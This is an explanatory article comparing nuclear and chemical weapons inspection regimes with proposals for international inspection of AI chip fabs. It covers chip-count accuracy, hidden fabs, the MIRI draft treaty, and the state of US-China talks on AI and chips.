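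The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran after visits in 2019 and 2020 under the protocol, which Iran was applying provisionally. The agency later assessed that these places had belonged to an organised, undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s (Nonpro Archive, 2025). The particles had remained there for years, even though Iran had cleaned up some of the sites.

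### The Hexapartite agreement

The owners of centrifuge plants were unwilling to let inspectors see the machines. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's oral history *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that inspectors asked to enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. They could count the cylinders outside but could not tell whether anyone inside was enriching uranium to weapons level.

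The owners had reason to object, because centrifuges spin extremely fast and anyone who learned how to make the rotor and bearings would be closer to building a secret plant. Inspections that spread those designs could contribute to the nuclear proliferation they were meant to prevent. Walker (2017) reports in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that such disagreements delayed a standard approach for more than a decade.

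In November 1980, the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia began negotiating safeguards for centrifuge enrichment plants with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared a centrifuge programme but could not agree on a common position. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal for Almelo. Some governments disagreed about whether safeguards should look for undeclared activities at all. According to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, the parties concluded after two and a half years that the best solution was "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the centrifuge halls.

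This worked because inspectors could look for cheating without seeing inside the centrifuges, where the secrets are. Operators connect centrifuges in groups called cascades, and pipes carry the gas between them. To make weapons-grade uranium, a cheating operator would typically have to connect cascades in a new order, feed enriched gas through again, or add a point for drawing gas off. Each of these changes can leave visible signs in the pipework.

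| Inside the centrifuge hall | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|
| Pipes, valves and connections | Trace them and compare them with reference photographs |
| Gas in the main pipes | Measure its enrichment from outside the pipe |
| Surfaces | Wipe them for particles, where the country has agreed |
| Gas samples | Allowed in principle, but operators seldom permit them |
| Permanent cameras | Usually forbidden |
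| Instrument displays | The operator may cover them |
| Rotors, bearings and other internal parts | No access, because they stay inside their casings |

Even the reference photographs contain sensitive information, so they normally stay at the plant in a locked container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authority. Neither can open it without the other noticing.

Inspectors enter the halls between four and 14 times a year, at times the country cannot predict, and typically get in within two hours of asking. According to Laughter, the negotiators thought two hours was long enough for an operator to protect its secrets but too short to remove all evidence of cheating. Some countries do not allow these visits at night or at weekends, which gives an operator some hours without inspections, but not enough to rebuild a cascade and produce much uranium.

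The number of visits matters if the misuse is brief. If *n* visits fall at random through the year, the chance that at least one falls in a particular month is

1 − (11/12)ⁿ

With four randomly timed visits a year, the chance that at least one falls in a given month is 29 percent, and with 14 it is 70 percent. This leaves out the other inspections, which are usually monthly, and the particles that a later visit might find. Still, surprise visits alone cannot meet a one-month target at a plant that gets few of them.

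The agreement also had gaps. The negotiators concentrated on production of highly enriched uranium, which they considered more dangerous than theft of the ordinary product. They gave less attention to the possibility that an operator would secretly bring in extra uranium and enrich it to the normal level. Laughter adds that the approach takes a lot of labour and would be expensive at the large plants built since. Newer plants may also be able to produce weapons material faster than the negotiators assumed.

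IAEA inspectors have also taken swipe samples at enrichment plants since 1996. Under a "mailbox" system, the operator files its records electronically at regular intervals, before it knows whether an inspector is coming. Inspectors can then arrive at short notice and check the cylinders against entries that the operator can no longer change. The IAEA says the system can provide the same verification with fewer inspection days.

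At Capenhurst in England, the operator has allowed an instrument on the product pipes since about 1995 that measures enrichment continuously. It sends the IAEA in Vienna a daily message showing only whether the equipment is working and the result is within the declared limit, so the agency doesn't receive the plant's operating data. If something looks wrong, an inspector has to visit to find out why. Swipe samples are less conclusive at Capenhurst because they still pick up traces of highly enriched uranium from an older plant next door.

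### Inspecting ordinary chemical plants

The six governments that negotiated the centrifuge agreement were friendly with one another, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies to almost every country, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. It also covers thousands of privately owned factories, most of which have never had anything to do with weapons.

The convention sorts chemicals by risk. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and substances very close to them. Schedule 2 covers less dangerous chemicals and ingredients that have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, an ingredient of many plastics. A plant that makes none of these may still be inspected if it produces more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals a year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for an organic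 chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because plants that handle these chemicals may be easier to convert to making weapons.

Governments collect the figures from companies and send them to the OPCW. Under the timetable in the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, reports on past activity are due within 90 days of the end of the year, and plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due at least 60 days before the year begins. Inspectors visit to check that the plant matches its declaration and is not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

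| Inspection | Notice | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge hall | 2 hours, typically | None fixed in the standard approach |
| Additional Protocol, inspectors already on a nuclear site | 2 hours | None fixed in the protocol |
| Additional Protocol, other visits | 24 hours | None fixed in the protocol |
| Schedule 2 chemical plant | 48 hours | Up to 96 hours on site |
| Schedule 3 or other chemical plant | 120 hours | Up to 24 hours on site |
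| Chemical challenge inspection | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | Entry to the site within 108 hours of arrival, then up to 84 hours inside |

The longest notice is five days, much shorter than the month a French-certified fab gets before a Common Criteria audit. In five days a company can lock away papers, but it would struggle to dismantle a production line and remove every trace.

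A plant manager can ask inspectors to keep out of areas that do not concern the convention. If inspectors need to check one of these areas, they and the government negotiate managed access. Under the convention's rules for its most intrusive inspections, the host may, for example, remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may also open only a set number of rooms, which inspectors choose at random, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

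The OPCW can also test samples without learning a company's recipe. Its inspectors carry equipment that separates a mixture and identifies its chemicals. In a "blinded" mode, the software compares the results with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and reports only matches. An inspector can learn that a tank contains no nerve agent without learning what is in it. The instrument at Capenhurst uses the same principle.

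The convention's confidentiality annex limits inspectors to the information they need for the inspection. The OPCW classifies the information they collect at one of three levels, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A commission of member states can hear disputes over leaks, but the OPCW is not liable when its staff break the rules. If a leak gave a company's process to a competitor, the company would have to pursue the individual responsible, who may have immunity unless the Director-General waives it. A foundry with billions invested in its process would probably ask for better protection.

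### The inspection that nobody requests

If one government suspects another, it can request a challenge inspection at any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The inspectors may not be citizens of either country. While negotiating access, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

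No government requested a challenge inspection in the first quarter-century of the Chemical Weapons Convention, despite suspicions of violations. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, and the OPCW found gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declarations for years. In October 2025, the OPCW's Director-General described the growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use as "of great concern" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025).

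Governments have good reasons not to request an inspection. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser may have helped to clear a guilty state. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and the other side can retaliate with a request of its own. Up to five days can pass between notice and entry, which is enough time to move a small stock of chemicals. Some people argue that the power to demand an inspection deters cheating even if nobody uses it, and that may be true, but because the power is untested, we don't know whether a suspected state would let inspectors in.

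The United States weakened the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection power through its 1998 implementing law, which allows the president to refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. Other governments could reasonably claim the same privilege.

### Refusing an inspector

Governments can also influence which inspectors come. The IAEA proposes inspectors by name, and a government can object then or at any time afterwards. If repeated refusals obstruct the work, the agency's board can consider the matter. The right to object lets a country keep out a known spy, and governments would be unlikely to accept inspections without it. But a government can also use it to remove the inspectors who know its plants best.

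In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of its core group for Iran. Inspections continued, so Iran could say it was still cooperating, but the replacements had to learn complicated plants from the beginning.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it harder for a government to reject inspectors. A government has 30 days to reject names on the OPCW's list, and silence counts as acceptance. It can remove an inspector from the list later, but the removal takes 30 days to have effect, and the government cannot reject members of a team once it has notice of an inspection. This is a better model for a chip verifier because the government has to object before it knows what the inspector will be looking at.

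### Coverage and cost

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries and carried out more than 3,000 inspections and similar visits at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency reached a conclusion for 175 of them. The other 15 countries had little or no nuclear material, but their outdated agreements gave the agency too little authority to check. The safeguards department costs roughly €150 million a year, not counting voluntary contributions, and has several hundred staff, about a third of whom are inspectors.

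The OPCW has about 500 staff and a total budget of around €80 million. It cut its planned industry inspections from 241 a year to 200 for 2024 and 2025. More than 4,000 plants are open to inspection, so an average plant can expect a visit about once in 20 years, though the riskiest receive far more. These inspections are frequent enough to make companies keep proper records, but they offer weak protection against a state that converts an unremarkable plant to weapons production.

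Cost would not be a serious obstacle to inspecting fabs on this scale, because there are only dozens of advanced fabs and each costs well over €10 billion to build.

### Iran and the loss of access

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed many of the IAEA's cameras the following year. It also refused to supply early design information for new plants, although the IAEA considered it legally obliged to. But inspectors could still visit its declared enrichment plants and measure the output. Just before Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That stockpile contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount that inspectors aim to detect within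 a month.

They have not been able to check it since. *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports from the board meeting of 19 November that the IAEA's only inspections in recent months were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA has never inspected one enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*). The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

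The agency now says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. In September 2026 its board referred the country to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. At the November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

Iran blames the attacks for its limits on inspections. It argues that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would inevitably see what inspectors learn and could use it to choose new targets. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that inspections could fully resume only after the hostilities and threats ended. The argument is convenient for a government with something to hide, and Iran was restricting access long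 before the bombing. But the objection is still serious, because confidentiality rules written to protect a company's technology do not reassure a country that expects an attack on the plant itself.

North Korea shows how a refusal of inspections can become permanent. In 1992, inspectors' samples contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced, and North Korea would not let them visit two suspected waste sites. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) quotes the IAEA as saying it has been unable to apply any safeguards there since April 2009. The agency monitors the country's plants through satellite images and public information.

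In both countries, the inspectors found a problem and reported it. The IAEA cannot force its way in, and the Security Council's permanent members often disagree about what to do. A neutral chip verifier would also depend on governments willing to act on its reports.

### Counting wafers like uranium

Under the nuclear rules, a country can ask the IAEA to draw a special accounting boundary around a commercially secret stage of a process. Inspectors then measure everything that enters and leaves the area and need to see much less of what happens inside. The same could be done with a fab's cleanroom, where the valuable secrets are the temperatures, gases, timings and machine settings that make up the process recipes.

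An inspector outside the cleanroom could count blank wafers going in, and finished wafers and scrap coming out. This would be more precise than accounting for uranium, because wafers are separate objects and do not leave deposits in pipes. In principle, every wafer could be accounted for, but the count would have to include broken wafers and test wafers, which fabs often polish and reuse. Fabs that make security chips already keep such records for Common Criteria audits, though only for sensitive products.

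An inspector who only counts wafers cannot tell how many are for AI accelerators. Suppose a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, and each accelerator wafer holds 65 large dies, of which 60 percent work. One million good accelerators would need about 25,600 wafers, just over 4 percent of the year's production. The inspector would have to know what was on each wafer to notice them.

Accelerator dies are usually much larger than phone chips, so an instrument at the factory exit could help identify them by measuring die size. Like the instrument at Capenhurst, it might report only whether the dies exceeded an agreed size, which would protect most of the other customers' designs. Splitting the accelerator into smaller dies would defeat this check, just as it defeats a transistor count, so inspectors would have to follow the wafers to the packaging company.

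A fab that wanted to hide good chips could record them as faulty, much as Rosenthal's operator hides uranium by overstating the waste. Inspectors could count the rejected dies and watch them being destroyed, but they would have to test some with the customer's test program to know whether they were really faulty. The fab might object even to the count, because it would reveal the yield.

### Where the comparison breaks down

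Highly enriched uranium at a plant that is supposed to make reactor fuel is itself evidence of a violation. But an accelerator is a legal product that the same fab may be making for dozens of customers, so inspectors would be looking for excess production or sales to a prohibited buyer. Swipe samples cannot detect either, and chips leave no distinctive particles in the building.

The pipes in a centrifuge hall may stay in place for years, so an inspector can compare them with old photographs. Fabs constantly move and replace machines, and engineers can switch a line to another product by loading different masks and recipes. An inspector who noticed a change would learn little from it. Explaining the change might also reveal the secrets that the cleanroom boundary was meant to protect.

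A foundry also holds secret designs that belong to foreign customers, and its government cannot speak for those customers. In the Hexapartite talks, the governments could speak for the plant owners, and both wanted to keep centrifuge designs away from other countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison because its inspectors visit private companies, but chemical plants don't usually make products to a rival's secret design.

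A fab would probably be harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. A centrifuge hall can fit in a tunnel, while an advanced fab needs a large site, a lot of electricity and water, and very specialised machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the newest processes use. Reports on equipment exports, like those the Additional Protocol requires, would therefore work better for fabs than for centrifuge plants, at least until other countries can make comparable machines.

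No treaty gives inspectors the right to enter fabs, although researchers have proposed one. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries accepted inspection partly in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology, and a chip agreement would have to offer China and the United States something of similar value. Neither has much experience of compulsory nuclear inspection, because both are recognised nuclear-weapon states and choose which civilian plants to offer to the IAEA. Their experience of being inspected on equal terms comes mainly from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which both declare their plants and admit OPCW inspectors. An American negotiator would probably ask for the same national security exemption that Congress wrote into the 1998 law implementing that convention, and a Chinese negotiator would have little reason to accept less.

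## Proposals for international inspection of chip production

Researchers who want governments to limit AI development have written the most detailed plans for inspecting fabs. No government has adopted any of these plans, so only their reasoning can be assessed.

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and proposals for inspecting chip production rely on this. If two governments agreed to limit training, each would want to know that the other was not secretly breaking the limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that a government could be confident of this if it knew where nearly all AI chips were and could confirm that they were not being used for prohibited training. They would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because a hall of AI chips looks much like any other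 building full of computers, and better networking may let several small data centres share one training run. Stolen chips are also hard to find again, so tracking has to start at the factory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced AI chips.

### Inspectors, cameras and registers

Scher and Thiergart propose that important chip plants register with a central verifier. International inspectors would visit the fabs, install cameras, interview employees and audit inventories. They would check that each plant has the capacity it declares, and that nobody there makes or ships chips without authorisation. Companies would document all transfers and storage to establish a chain of custody from the fab to the data centre. A registry would list each chip's owner and location, and inspectors would visit the data centres to look for a random sample of the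 listed chips.

Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspection as highly feasible within a year. The rating depends heavily on their explicit assumption that governments want an agreement about as much as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They expect tracking raw materials and components to be harder and to take one to three years. They also assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on evasion, which would make it a much tougher opponent than the thieves and bribed employees considered in a Common Criteria audit. Their paper excludes enforcement, so the plan does not cover what happens if a fab refuses to admit inspectors.

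### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

A later proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), does cover refusal. It is a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. Scher and colleagues fear that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction, and they want to halt its development, possibly for decades. Readers can assess whether the proposed inspections would work without accepting that forecast.

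The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for those above 10²². To enforce these limits, it would require owners to house large groups of chips in declared, monitored facilities, though they could keep the chips. This applies to any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

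| Question | Answer in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Who inspects? | A new Coalition Technical Body, while the United States and China also run their own checks |
| Whom does it answer to? | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, which appoints its head and can recall them |
| Access to chip plants | Monitoring of memory and logic fabs, testing, packaging and assembly, by methods left to an annex |
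| Access to a suspected site | Within 24 hours of the Council's approval, at most 20 times a year in each country |
| Funding | Contributions from the Council's members |
| A plant that nobody can monitor | Must stop making AI chips until it has acceptable monitoring |
| A country that breaks the rules | Extra monitoring, loss of chips or sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |

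Inspectors would track each new chip from the fab until someone installs it in a declared facility. Each country would send the Technical Body a register of its large chip groups, with serial numbers where they exist, and update it at least every 90 days. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the Technical Body would have to approve the move. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but the whole Council would have to agree to sales of chipmaking equipment. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could build up a stock and then leave the treaty.

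The draft treaty's main weakness is that its Council acts only by consensus. Any member country can ask for a challenge inspection, but both Washington and Beijing must approve it, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused government cannot block an inspection by itself.

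If China refused an inspection, the United States would still have the right to act alone. The draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, and the Council reviews them afterwards. A refusal could therefore lead to nothing or to an attack on a data centre. Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty allows, and that an explicit threat deters cheating. That may be right, but the country making the threat would also be judging the evidence, which a neutral verifier is supposed to prevent.

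The two governments would rely mainly on their own intelligence services, and the Technical Body would coordinate. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for rivals inspecting each other on such terms. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of designated former missile plants for 13 years, weigh vehicles leaving the plants and X-ray some of them. Accelerators would be harder to monitor this way than missiles, which need a large vehicle, because a worker could carry several out in a bag.

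Taiwan's status is also a problem, because TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI, and Beijing does not accept Taiwan as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for chips similar to the existing agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA, under which Taiwan admits the agency's inspectors. The precedent is useful, but China has only one vote and no veto on the IAEA's board, whereas under the draft it would help run the body that inspects Taiwan's most valuable factories, and Taiwan would have no seat.

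### Other plans from 2025 and 2026

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors, with broad access, inside the laboratories that develop AI instead of in chip plants. It argues that human observers could start now, without waiting years for tamper-proof chips. The same reasoning favours counting chips by hand at a fab. Inspectors can work only in laboratories they know about, but a chip count also gives some evidence about secret ones, since they need chips too.

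*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report on the same problem, has authors from more than 20 institutions, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western researchers together. Much of this work thus comes from a small circle of organisations, so agreement between the plans is weaker support for them than if the authors had worked separately.

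The Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and colleagues in November 2026, with authors from the United States, China and elsewhere. They look at how to turn broad goals for AI governance into specific, checkable claims, and they group the methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also discuss how the United States and China could develop verification tools that both would trust. That trust would matter at a fab, because managers of a Chinese plant would suspect a chip-counting instrument built only by American engineers of recording more than the count.

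### Counting a month's production

None of these plans works through how accurate a chip count would be, so consider an imaginary fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month. Each wafer holds 60 large accelerator dies, and 70 percent of them work:

10,000 × 60 × 0.70 = 420,000 good chips

The inspectors can count wafers precisely, but suppose they know the yield only to within three percentage points. The number of chips in doubt is the number of dies times the uncertainty in the yield:

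10,000 × 60 × 0.03 = 18,000 chips

The fab could report a yield of 67 percent, secretly sell 18,000 chips a month, and stay within the inspectors' margin of error. Over a year, that is 216,000 chips. Honest errors would partly cancel out, leaving about 62,000 chips in doubt over the year if each month's error were independent. A cheating fab would understate its yield every month, so inspectors should plan for the larger figure.

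If each were as fast as an H100 and ran at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, those 18,000 chips would together take about 16 hours to reach the 10²⁴ operations that the draft treaty bans.

More checks would reduce the doubt. The precision figures in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much each check could help:

| What the inspectors check | Assumed precision | Chips in doubt each month |
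|---|---|---|
| Wafers started, with an estimated yield | Yield known to within 3 points | 18,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory delivered, at six stacks per chip | Deliveries match use to within 1 percent | 4,200 |
| Good dies entering packaging and finished chips leaving it | Packaging losses known to within half a point | 2,100 |
| Every die, whether packaged or scrapped | Count accurate to 0.1 percent | 600 |

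Inspectors could check reported production of AI accelerators against sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. This check is useful because the evidence comes from a different company. Two or three firms make most of this memory. Hiding 18,000 accelerators, at six stacks each, would take 108,000 extra stacks, which would appear in the memory makers' sales unless one of them joined in the deception. The check is weaker if the packager has old stocks of memory or the country can make its own.

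A count at packaging reveals when good dies go missing on the packaging line, but it works only if inspectors cover every plant that can package such chips. Otherwise, a fab that conceals good dies at the wafer test will send them to a plant without inspectors.

Controlling the scrap deals with the yield problem. If inspectors can account for all 600,000 dies, they do not need to estimate how many should have worked. The fab hands over 180,000 rejects, and inspectors watch a machine destroy them. Some of the rejects may be good, but nobody can use them once they are destroyed, so the inspectors do not need the customer's test program. Under a similar rule in the draft treaty, a broken AI chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the scrap contains real accelerator dies and not cheap substitutes. Measuring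 a random sample would help.

An instrument could keep the yield secret by checking that dies in and dies out match, and reporting only whether they do.

Serial numbers link the count of chips a fab made to the chips in data centres, but they do not establish that count. An unregistered chip in a server rack reveals a gap in the records, and the same number on two chips reveals a forgery. Inspectors can detect missing declared chips by picking numbers from the register and asking to see the chips. To find chips that nobody registered, they would also have to pick racks at random and read the numbers there. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined state can defeat ordinary serial numbers. They prefer a secret key inside the chip, or a fingerprint based on tiny random differences from manufacturing, and estimate that either would take one to three years to develop.

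If every check worked, a cheat would have to stay within the smallest margin, 600 chips a month or 7,200 a year. Those chips could still break the draft's limit in less than two days, though they would need more than five months if the limit were 100 times higher. Counting production can therefore limit the size of a secret project but cannot rule one out at the scale the draft treaty is meant to stop. The draft relies on intelligence services, whistleblowers and data centre inspections to find projects that the counts miss.

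Counting new chips also misses existing ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Hidden production of 18,000 chips a month would take more than four years to reach the upper figure. They propose that governments trace existing chips through sales records, starting with the largest data centres. They hope to register groups of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and groups of more than 100 by day 100, but allow two years for the smallest groups the treaty covers.

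### Hidden fabs

A count at declared fabs would miss chips made at an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart think that secretly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult. Satellites can spot the construction, and only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. At most a few thousand people know how to design and make advanced chips, and the project would need many of them. Scher and Thiergart believe that tracking the lithography machines would probably prevent covert production for years, and that rewards and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to expose an attempt.

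This argument is convincing for the newest processes but less so for older ones, because many fabs already own the older lithography machines. Older chips are slower and use more power, but a government willing to spend billions could make up for this by using more of them. The draft treaty counts chips made on 28 nm or newer processes as "advanced", so inspectors would have to watch far more than 20 fabs to make sure none had switched to AI chips. Scher and Thiergart also worry that highly capable AI could help a country develop another way to make chips.

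Most cheats would find it easier to divert chips from a declared fab, or to describe accelerators as something else, than to build a secret fab. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can recognise an AI chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and its matrix-multiplication circuits. But the memory is visible only after packaging, so inspectors at a fab would have to judge bare dies by their size and layout.

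A government could also declare that a fab does military work and keep inspectors out. Under the draft, the fab would have to stop making AI chips, but its government could veto the Technical Body's decisions if that government sat on the Council. Other countries would have to estimate the fab's output from outside, and private analysts' estimates of Chinese production already vary widely.

### Trade secrets and altered chips

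An inspection team with cameras and access to stock records could learn a lot about a fab's business. The draft treaty requires the Technical Body to protect commercial secrets, but also to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China without filtering. A South Korean memory maker would have to accept that the Chinese government, which supports its Chinese competitors, would see its production records.

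Scher and colleagues include the clause because they expect each government to insist on analysing the evidence itself, since neither will trust the other or the Technical Body. But a government could check the work without keeping the data. The raw records could stay at the fab under a joint seal, as the reference photographs do in centrifuge plants, and inspectors from both countries could open them together. For data centres, the draft already allows more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners where a site is sensitive. The same rule could apply to fabs.

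Inspectors can count chips by tracking wafers, dies, memory and scrap, none of which reveals the process recipes. They would need far more sensitive information to check whether a chip is what it seems. A maker could use firmware to hold an accelerator below its full speed until it has left the plant, or build in a flaw that lets its government forge the chip's identity. Inspectors could identify a slowed accelerator by its die size and memory, which firmware cannot change. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country look for built-in flaws by reviewing the designs and testing a few randomly chosen chips. The laboratory tests showed that checking a whole accelerator die by microscope could take years.

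One proposal would reduce the inspection work by placing a simple secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor would report the chip's location or limit what the chip does. Because it can be slow, makers could use an older process and a much smaller die, which inspectors could examine in days. Developing the processor would take an estimated one to two years, and producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. But both countries would have to trust the design of the processor and the case, and nobody has yet shown that such a case would withstand a government's best engineers.

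### Inspectors, blocs and costs

Inspecting 20 fabs around the clock, with six posts at each, would take about 600 people, since covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five. That is more than the entire staff of the OPCW, and it would not cover any memory or packaging plants.

Accountants and customs officers could fill most inspectorate posts after some training, but fab engineers and chip designers are in short supply. Scher and colleagues estimate that the most important hardware companies employ about a million people, of whom only a few thousand may be crucial researchers. The inspectorate could keep its few experts at headquarters and send them to sites where the counts do not match.

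A neutral verifier would also have to decide which countries its inspectors come from. The November declaration on AI supply chains, by the United States and nine partners, grew out of Pax Silica, a group the United States set up in December 2025. The State Department said then that it did not intend to isolate any country, according to VOA, but China would see a verifier staffed by this group as serving one side. The draft treaty avoids this by giving Washington and Beijing equal power. For instance, a challenge inspection team would need the approval of both the country that requested it and the country it visits.

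This would give control to two countries instead of one bloc. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would open their chip plants or limit their equipment sales under rules they could not vote on. The draft lets the Council add members only if Washington and Beijing both agree. The Council's members also fund the inspectorate, so either country could cripple it by withholding its share.

A small fee on each chip would make it harder to cut off the inspectorate's funding. If the inspectorate cost about €150 million a year, as much as the IAEA's safeguards department, and only the hypothetical fab's five million chips a year were charged, the fee would be €30 per chip. By comparison, Chinese companies were paying about $27,000 for an H200.

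Delays would cost the industry much more than fees. At that price, a one-week stop at the hypothetical fab would hold up about $2.6 billion of chips, so managers would fear an inspector with the power to halt shipments. A sensible rule would let chips leave under seal while inspectors resolve a discrepancy.

The draft treaty would also impose costs that have little to do with inspection. It bans research into faster or more efficient AI chips, because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide, and the Council could cap production. Chipmakers would lose much of the business of selling better chips each year. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would be expensive for industry but consider the cost justified by the risk of extinction. Governments that only want to count chips would need neither measure.

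### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed international inspection of fabs. Their talks in 2026 have covered AI safety but not chips. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. The United States issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

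Some of the pressure for a deal comes from the AI industry. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI work, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* in the newsletter amodo. Chinese officials dismissed American technology leaders' calls to slow down as "fear-mongering", according to *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* in The Business Times.

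On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent described the proposal as a communication channel, which is much less than a treaty. According to The Jakarta Post's *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (2026), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for the AI talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue.

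The Jakarta Post also quotes Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, who wanted Trump and Xi to go further and ban AI that improves itself. Later that month, the leaders agreed to set up the safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By mid-November it was still not working, and VOA reports that the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

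Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account of the meeting mentioned chips. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry. If that continues, American export records will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power, and Washington will have more reason to want chips counted inside Chinese fabs.

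Beijing has a strong reason to refuse international inspection while US export controls remain. Inspectors in a Chinese fab would see how many advanced chips it makes, how many fail, and which foreign machines it depends on. American officials could use that information to decide what to restrict next. China would be helping to enforce controls it wants removed, and would get nothing in return.

Under the draft treaty, members accept inspection and in return can normally buy AI chips from one another. The United States would have to give up most of its restrictions on China, and Scher and colleagues admit that it would lose its lead in AI under their plan. They also describe smaller steps, such as each country confidentially disclosing every year where its data centres are and what hardware they use. The two governments could try that without opening a fab to inspectors, but they would have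 to start talking about chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
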